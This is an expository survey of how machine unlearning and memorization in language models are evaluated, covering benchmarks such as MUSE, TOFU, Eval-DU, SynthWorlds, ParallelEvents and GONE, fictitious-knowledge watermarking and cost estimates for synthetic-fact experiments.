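Copyright mainly protects how an author tells a story, though it can also protect detailed characters and plots. Anyone may say that Harry's owl is named Hedwig, but copying out a chapter can infringe copyright. A developer who receives a complaint therefore needs to know whether the model reproduces the text (verbatim memorization) and has much less reason to care whether it knows the story (factual memorization). Question-and-answer tests like the one for *Who's Harry Potter?* measure factual memorization. A model could fail all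 300 questions and still recite a page when given its first sentence. TOFU's users can ignore the distinction because the model has to forget everything in an invented author's profile, including both the wording and the facts.

MUSE, a benchmark from 2024, measures the two separately. The name stands for Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation, and the test material consists of news articles and the Harry Potter books. Three of the six measures concern forgetting:

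- whether the model continues a passage word for word
- whether it can answer questions about the content
- whether an outsider can tell that the text was once in the training data

The other three concern how well the model keeps its remaining knowledge, how well the method works on larger amounts of text, and what happens after several removal requests in a row. For the books, the material to keep comes from a Harry Potter fan wiki, so a method has to remove the novels without removing what fans have written about them.

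That is close to what copyright law would require, but MUSE still counts correct answers about the books as a failure to forget. The novels and the wiki share many facts. A model that forgot Rowling's sentences but remembered her plot would do badly on one of the six measures, though its developer might have done everything a court would require.

Testing the wording has its own difficulty, because a model can complete text that was never in its training data, at least as developers usually define this. By the common definition, a passage is in the data if the data contain a run of n tokens from it, where n might be 50. Liu and colleagues found that their retrained model could still complete about 40% of the passages they had deleted. To show how someone could deliberately get around the definition, they also fine-tuned models on text constructed to share no run of n tokens with a chosen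 passage, and the models still learned to complete the passage.

One way to do this is to cut the passage into overlapping pieces. For example, one training document could contain tokens 1 to 40 of a 60-token passage, and another could contain tokens 21 to 60. Together they contain the whole passage, but a search for 50-token matches finds nothing because neither document has 50 consecutive tokens from it. People who quote different parts of a famous page produce a similar effect by accident. A developer could therefore truthfully report that a search found no copy of the page, even though the model can recite it.

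Judging what a model has read by the passages it completes can also lead to overestimates. Many of those passages are not literary writing. When Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the deletion experiment on an OLMo model with 1 billion parameters, software licences and other boilerplate were especially common among the texts it had memorized. Such text exists in many near-copies, so completing it is poor evidence that the model read any particular one.

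### Ten routes to one fact

A simple calculation gives an idea of what redundancy does to unlearning. Call any way of getting a fact out of a model a route. It could be a direct question, a quotation to finish, or a plot summary from which the fact follows. Suppose that an unlearning method closes any given route with a probability of 0.9. A fact with only one route is then gone with a probability of 0.9. If a fact has ten routes and they close independently of each other,

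probability that all ten are closed = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

At least one route stays open in about two cases out of three. To do as well on this fact as on the one with a single route, the method would have to close each route with a probability of 0.9^(1/10), or about 0.99, which means reducing its failure rate on a benchmark of isolated facts from one in ten to about one in a hundred.

The figure of 0.35 depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If all ten routes pass through the same place in the network, they may open and close together, in which case the probability that all ten are closed is 0.9. Alternatively, the method might always miss exactly one route, a different one each time. Each route would still be closed 90% of the time, but the probability that all ten are closed would be 0. A mixture is more realistic. If the routes act as one in half of all cases and independently in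 the other half, the probability is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.35 ≈ 0.62. In all of these examples, one route in ten stays open on average, but the examples differ in whether the open routes are spread over many facts or concentrated in a few.

Earlier experiments suggest which routes to a fact unlearning closes at the same time. Krishnan and colleagues made models fail questions about invented people, but the models could still complete those people's biographies. The audits of the Harry Potter model found a similar gap between completing sentences and choosing among options. But Wu and colleagues found that facts learned in three similar wordings were usually no harder to remove than facts learned in one. Ten paraphrases of a question may therefore be little more than one route, while a question, a quotation and a chain of reasoning count as separate routes. Real knowledge has more of these separate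 routes than invented facts do. TOFU mostly tests paraphrases of its own questions, so a good score on it is little evidence about the other routes.

### Planting invented facts to catch copying

Redundancy causes problems for authors as well as developers. If a chatbot can retell a novel, its developer can say it learned the story from reviews. To prove that a model trained on a particular page, an author needs that page to contain something that appears nowhere else, ideally an invented fact.

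Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, turned this idea into a statistical test. They invented a dish called Heritage Pie and drew its properties at random from lists of plausible values, which made it an Argentine dish containing pheasant, okra and papaya. They had a Llama model write many different documents about it. A website owner could hide such text where scraping programs would collect it but human visitors wouldn't see it.

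To find out whether a model has read the documents, they measure its loss, or prediction error, on the planted fact and on 1,000 versions with other values, such as a Heritage Pie from France with turkey. Then they calculate

z = (loss on the planted fact − average loss on the other versions) ÷ (standard deviation of the losses on the other versions)

Suppose the other versions have an average loss of 4.0 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the planted fact has a loss of 2.5. Then z is (2.5 − 4.0) ÷ 0.3 = −5. A value below about −1.7 would occur by chance only one time in twenty. The researchers compare the planted fact with versions they could have drawn but didn't, as "The Secret Sharer" does with its canaries.

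In models with 160 million parameters, trained on 100 million tokens, 256 documents (less than 0.1% of the data) were enough for a significant result at every document length tested. Facts with more independent properties gave a stronger signal. Varying the wording weakened the signal slightly, but also protected the documents from filters that delete repeated text. Those filters caught about half of an older kind of watermark made of identical passages.

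Cui and colleagues then continued pretraining OLMo-7B on 100 million tokens of ordinary text and 1,000 documents about the pie. The z-score was −5.4, and it was still −4.6 after they fine-tuned the model to answer quiz questions. Many companies don't reveal the probabilities behind a chatbot's answers, so the team also tested the model without them, by asking it about the pie's properties 100 times. Its answers were right 76.5% of the time, far more often than chance would predict.

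The conditions of the test with the larger model favored detection. The documents made up roughly half a percent of the added text and came at the very end of training, while a single website is a minute part of the trillions of tokens that a company would use. In the small models, the signal weakened as the amount of ordinary text grew. A watermark also has to stay secret. Cui and colleagues' paper includes the recipe for Heritage Pie, so a future model could learn it from the paper, and knowing the recipe would then not show that the model had trained on anyone's website. Even a clear result shows only that the model trained on the planted documents, not that it can reproduce the book they were meant to protect.

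### A person named in one document

Some real facts are nearly as isolated as Heritage Pie. Suppose one article in a local newspaper mentions that a retired teacher used to work in Bruges, and no other page names her. Little else that a model has learned depends on where she worked. The model couldn't relearn the fact from reviews or summaries, because there are none, and could at best guess the city from her surname. Maini and colleagues designed TOFU with a similar person in mind, and an invented author is a fair comparison for her. If a method can't make a model forget Carmen Montenegro, there is little reason to expect it to make a model forget where the teacher worked.

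A few differences remain. The teacher appeared in the pretraining data, not in a last round of fine-tuning, so the model may have retained nothing usable from a single mention. If other sites have copied the article, the developer has to find every copy, and a search for the teacher's name will turn up other people who share it. The article may also mention her in the same sentence as the mayor, and facts about the mayor should stay in the model. Wu and colleagues found that facts connected in this way are hard to separate even when all of them are invented.

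The wording of a little-read book resembles an invented fact. It has one source, few people quote it, and nobody could reconstruct its sentences from a summary, so experiments with invented documents should be a fair guide to how models memorize it. A hazardous detail that appears in only one paper is less similar to an invented fact than it seems. Removing the paper takes away the only direct source, but a model that knows the surrounding science well may still be able to work out the detail.

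## Can invented facts be made as connected as real ones?

The facts in TOFU stand alone, and the linked relations in *Behemoth* only connect one number code to another. Other researchers have tried to give fiction more structure by inventing families, renaming a part of the real world or writing a consistent future.

### Forgetting everything that gives a fact away

If a model can no longer name Berit Halloway's mother after unlearning, but can still name her brother and her brother's mother, the missing fact can be worked out from the other two. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) therefore proposes a stricter standard called deep unlearning, which counts a fact as forgotten only if it can't be derived from the facts the model retains.

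Suppose a model has learned that Ingrid is Berit's mother, along with five related facts. Those five facts give the model three more ways to work out who Berit's mother is.

| Route to Berit's mother | Facts it requires |
|---|---|
| The same relationship in reverse | Berit is a child of Ingrid |
| Through the brother | Tomas is Berit's full brother, and Ingrid is Tomas's mother |
| Through the grandmother | Solveig is Berit's grandmother on her mother's side, and Ingrid is Solveig's only daughter |

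To forget Berit's mother deeply, the model must lose the target fact, the reverse fact, one of the two facts about Tomas and one of the two about Solveig. That is four facts in total, and there are 2 × 2 = 4 ways to choose them. The study calls each choice a minimal deep unlearning set, because restoring any fact in it would reopen a route. Its main score is

recall = (facts in the set that the model has lost) ÷ (facts in the set)

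for whichever set gives the highest value. If the model loses the target, the reverse fact and the link between Berit and Tomas, but remembers both facts about Solveig, recall is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. Anyone can still derive the answer through the grandmother. The same is true of any recall below 1, provided that the researchers have found every minimal set.

The study's dataset, Eval-DU, covers 100 invented people. Wu and colleagues, who later reused it, count 862 facts about these people's families, birth years, birthplaces and jobs. To keep the details plausible, a program made children's birth years fit their mothers', usually placed children in the state where a parent was born, and chose jobs that existed at the time.

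The researchers fine-tuned four models on this data and tried to remove 55 family facts, one at a time. The table shows the share of the other facts each model still got right once recall reached at least 0.8.

| Method | GPT-2 XL | Phi-1.5 | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| NPO | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Task vector | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
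| Method from *Who's Harry Potter?* | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Even in the best result, removing one fact also removes nearly a quarter of the others, and at a recall of 0.8 the target can still be deduced. Removing only the target was much easier, and gradient ascent did that without much damage. A revision of the study adds real facts with one-step deductions and again finds that methods either leave the target deducible or remove too many other facts.

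The task was hard because the methods trained only on the target and had no list of the facts that supported it. A minimal set can contain more than ten facts. Models lost supporting facts only as a side effect, and the losses were only partly concentrated on the right facts. When gradient ascent reached a recall of 0.8 on the Llama models, they had lost about 40% of the other family facts but less than 20% of the biographical ones. The supporting facts disappeared more often than other family facts, but some of that difference comes from scoring the best match among many sets, with between 6 and 17 sets found for more than half of the targets.

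The standard also assumes perfect reasoning, since it counts which facts remain and not whether the model can combine them. This makes it harsh on a model that must answer without writing out its steps, which Balesni and colleagues found models usually need to do. But it is also too lenient, because it includes only rules that always hold. Children in Eval-DU normally have their father's surname, so a model that has lost every fact leading to Reid Perry's father could still guess that the father is a Perry.

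No one can list all the routes by which a real fact can be inferred from others. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) took 200 target facts for each model tested from YAGO3-10, a database of more than a million facts drawn largely from Wikipedia. The paper gathered supporting facts up to three links from each target and reports that facts presumed forgotten may survive through related ones. But the database has only 37 types of relation, so it may miss some routes. Eval-DU has a complete list of facts and rules, but nearly all of its links are between family members.

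### One world under two sets of names

Changing one real fact is a poor way to create a richly connected fiction, because the change can contradict other facts. *PhantomWiki* (2025) points out that moving Mozart's birth to 2025 would also require changing Beethoven's article, which says the two might have met in 1787. *SYNTHWORLDS* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) avoided such contradictions by renaming everything at once.

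Researchers took a connected set of about 161,000 facts from Wikidata, gave every named person, place and organization a new name of the same kind, and changed the dates. Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent and Toronto became Metrovale, so the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale. A language model then wrote more than 6,000 linked pages about the renamed world, and a second step restored the real names and dates to produce a matching copy. The two copies have the same sentences, links and facts except for the names and dates.

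One question asks who gave his name to the city where Ryan Reynolds was born. A model may know that Reynolds comes from Vancouver and that the city is named after George Vancouver. In the invented copy, the question is about Derek Veylan, who was born in Metronis, a city named after Altheon Metronis. The reasoning has the same two steps, but nothing the model learned in pretraining supplies either of them. The difference in scores therefore measures what stored knowledge contributes:

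knowledge advantage = score with real names − score with invented names

Gu and colleagues tested six models on 1,200 such questions, scoring the overlap between their answers and the right ones from 0 to 100. Without any documents, the models scored about 20 with real names and almost 0 with invented ones. The researchers also set 1,000 navigation tasks, in which a model must get from one page to another by following links. When the models could see only the links, the share of tasks they completed was 20 to 30 percentage points higher with real names.

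Access to the documents changed the advantage in different ways.

| Help given to the model | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Questions: one search of the documents | Grew by 4.0 points | Grew by 1.3 points |
| Questions: repeated searches while reasoning | Shrank by 5.2 points | Shrank by 10.3 points |
| Navigation: full text of each page | Shrank by 9.3 points | Shrank by 7.0 points |

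Given the right pages along with some irrelevant ones, the models did as well with invented names as with real ones, or better. So they could follow the reasoning in an unfamiliar world, and most of their trouble with the questions was in finding the pages. When navigating, they used knowledge of the real world as a shortcut. One model trying to reach the Brussels metropolitan area reasoned that Ghent is in Belgium and so probably links to pages about Brussels, although no page it had visited mentioned Belgium. When only the links were visible, GPT-5-mini brought in outside names like this in 48% of its steps.

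The subtraction doesn't cleanly measure how much stored knowledge helps. Stored knowledge can also lower scores, which may be why some were higher with invented names, and the formula gives only the net effect. The search software used a language model to index each copy and found fewer of the right pages in the invented one, so part of the real copy's advantage comes from the search tool. A detailed page about Caleb Ardent's research might also trigger a model's stored knowledge of Hinton.

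SynthWorlds is much closer to real knowledge in structure than Eval-DU is. It has 354 types of relation and, like the web, a few heavily linked pages among many obscure ones. But it gives models the facts in documents instead of training them on the facts. Researchers could fine-tune a model on the invented copy and then try to remove one person from the model. However, the text has only about 1.5 million tokens for 161,000 facts, or about nine tokens per fact, so most facts would appear about once, in one wording.

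### A consistent future

SynthWorlds has no connection to the real world, whereas most new facts concern people and places that a model already knows. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (Zheng, Shao and colleagues, 2026) sets its fictional events between 2030 and 2035, so they can involve real countries and teams without contradicting anything that has happened. Its dataset, ParallelEvents, covers elections, sports tournaments, natural disasters, new cities and economic crises.

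It consists of 41 networks of facts with 24,530 people, places, events and other entities. The invented Typhoon Kael, for example, has winds of 130 knots, strikes Japan and causes floods in Okinawa in 2032. A language model generated the events from the patterns of real ones in Wikidata, keeping details that are already fixed, such as the venue of a scheduled tournament. People then checked that each event made sense by itself and alongside the others. For example, they checked that a typhoon's severity matched its wind speed and that no two disasters struck the same place at the same time. They had to edit about 35% of the entities.

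The dataset may be less connected than these totals suggest. By one count in the paper, its 1,665 links are split among 658 groups that don't connect to each other, or about 2.5 links per group.

The future setting avoids most conflicts with what models know. For each changed fact, Zheng and colleagues counted how many Wikipedia articles mention both its subject and the old answer. In CounterFact, 10.16% of these pairs appear together in at least 1,000 articles, and in MQuAKE-CF, another set of false edits, 38.43% do. In ParallelEvents, only 0.39% do. When Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on false edits to such common pairs, it correctly answered only 17.86% of questions about related facts. The likely reason is that the edits contradict what the model already knows, but edits to common subjects also have more consequences for the model to get right.

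The tests cover single facts, answers that take about three linked facts on average, and likely consequences that the dataset doesn't state, such as a disaster's effect on the economy. The researchers first tried methods that look up the new facts and put them in the prompt. With these methods, the same Llama model averaged 17.09% and declined to answer 72.53% of the time, even when the relevant facts were in the prompt. Models learn to decline questions about events they have no way of knowing about, and a question about 2032 appears to be one of these. A low score on ParallelEvents may therefore reflect this tendency to decline as well as a failure to take in the facts.

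The SYNAPSE method trains a model on machine-written news reports of about 1,000 words each, then on questions with preferred and rejected answers. The preferred answers reason step by step, while the rejected ones are outdated, made up or needlessly evasive. In a test with 542 new facts, SYNAPSE scored about 14 points higher than earlier methods, and it did better still when the model could also look up ten facts. But because SYNAPSE teaches new facts, written reasoning and a willingness to answer together, we can't tell from its overall score how much each contributed.

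The setting will also work only until the real 2034 World Cup takes place. New models will then learn the real result, and the invented one will become another false claim about a real event.

### Connections taken from real knowledge

Researchers can also study existing links between real facts. In *GONE*, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) took facts about 212 subjects from Wikidata and from ConceptNet, a database of everyday associations such as what an object is used for. They kept only facts that the models already knew, and made the models unlearn each one using a single direct question. They then tested the models with paraphrases of that question, the reversed question, and questions that reach the answer through two or three links. To measure damage to other knowledge, they used facts about the same subject whose answers had no short path to the forgotten answer. For example,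 a model made to forget Einstein's Nobel Prize should still know where he was born.

The table gives results for a Llama-3 chat model on the Wikidata facts. The first three columns show how much of the right answer was missing from the model's reply, so 1 means complete forgetting. The last column shows how much of the right answer remained in the reply for facts the model was supposed to keep.

| Method | Direct question | Reversed question | Linked questions | Facts to keep |
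|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| NPO | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.94 |
| NEDS | 1.00 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

NPO removed much of the direct answer but left most of the reversed one. Dahal and colleagues' own method, NEDS, adds training on ten neighbouring facts to NPO and closed far more of the routes. The pattern depends on the model, since NPO alone was almost perfect on direct and linked questions with a Mistral model. In the last column, NPO appears to have improved the model's knowledge from 0.73 to 0.94. No unlearning method should do that, so the word-overlap score probably reflects changes in how the model phrases its answers.

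The everyday associations from ConceptNet were much harder to remove than the encyclopedic facts. Gradient ascent and NPO had little effect on them, and the editing methods worked somewhat better. Both kinds of knowledge are real and come from pretraining, so the gap can't be due to invention or the stage of training, which confound comparisons between TOFU's invented authors and real celebrities. Dahal and colleagues suggest that common sense is more deeply embedded in the weights. The same result would occur if everyday associations were repeated more often in the training data and were easier to infer from other knowledge. Thousands of unrelated texts show that people cut things with knives, and a model that lost what it learned from them could still infer this from the word "knife" in a recipe. Many everyday questions also have several good answers, which makes forgetting harder to score.

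Invented facts have no equivalent of general knowledge, such as the fact that doctors work in hospitals. Even SynthWorlds renames only particular people, places and things, and leaves general knowledge unchanged.

### What it would cost to go further

Real facts reach a model through text by many writers who learned of them separately. The amount of text is easier to imitate than the independence of its sources. Slocum and colleagues needed 1 to 5 million tokens of varied documents to implant one fact in a model. If each document covered only one fact, Eval-DU's 862 facts would take 0.9 to 4.3 billion tokens, which a language model could write for $900 to $4,300 at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens. The 161,000 facts in SynthWorlds would take 161 to 805 billion tokens and cost up to $805,000. Covering many facts in each document would reduce these totals a lot.

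But a million documents written by one model from one description are not independent. Real witnesses notice different things, make mistakes and contradict each other. An experimenter could give several models partial and conflicting notes, but people would have to check that the invented world was still consistent. ParallelEvents needed manual edits to about 8,600 entities. At five minutes each, those edits would have taken roughly 700 hours, and that was for a fairly small world.

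The facts should also enter the model in pretraining. Wu and colleagues gave the expense as one reason for not testing this. A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at six operations per parameter per token, so an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, like the largest in *Hubble*, needs

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10¹¹) = 2.4 × 10²² operations

A processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would take about 17,000 hours. Including the twin model needed for comparison, the total cost would be about $67,000 at an assumed $2 per processor-hour. That is a minor expense for a large company but a significant one for many university groups, especially if they want to repeat the experiment with different facts.

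Years of reuse are harder to simulate. After a real event, people summarize the first reports, others quote the summaries, and eventually writers mention the event in passing because they assume that everyone knows it. A program could imitate this by having each generation of documents draw only on the previous one. Besides costing money, this would let errors accumulate. If each rewriting preserved a fact with a probability of 0.98, only 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82% of the documents would still have it right after ten generations. The experimenter would then have to check every document to know how often the model had been shown the fact, and in what form.

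Connecting invented facts to practical skill would require an invented craft that works. Gu and colleagues suggest renaming programming libraries and their functions. This would take little work, but a model would apply all its real programming ability to the renamed version. A new programming language with unusual rules would be a better test. Its designers would have to write an interpreter, a manual and a large collection of programs, but a computer could check every program by running it. Researchers could then make a model forget the manual and see whether it could still write code that runs.
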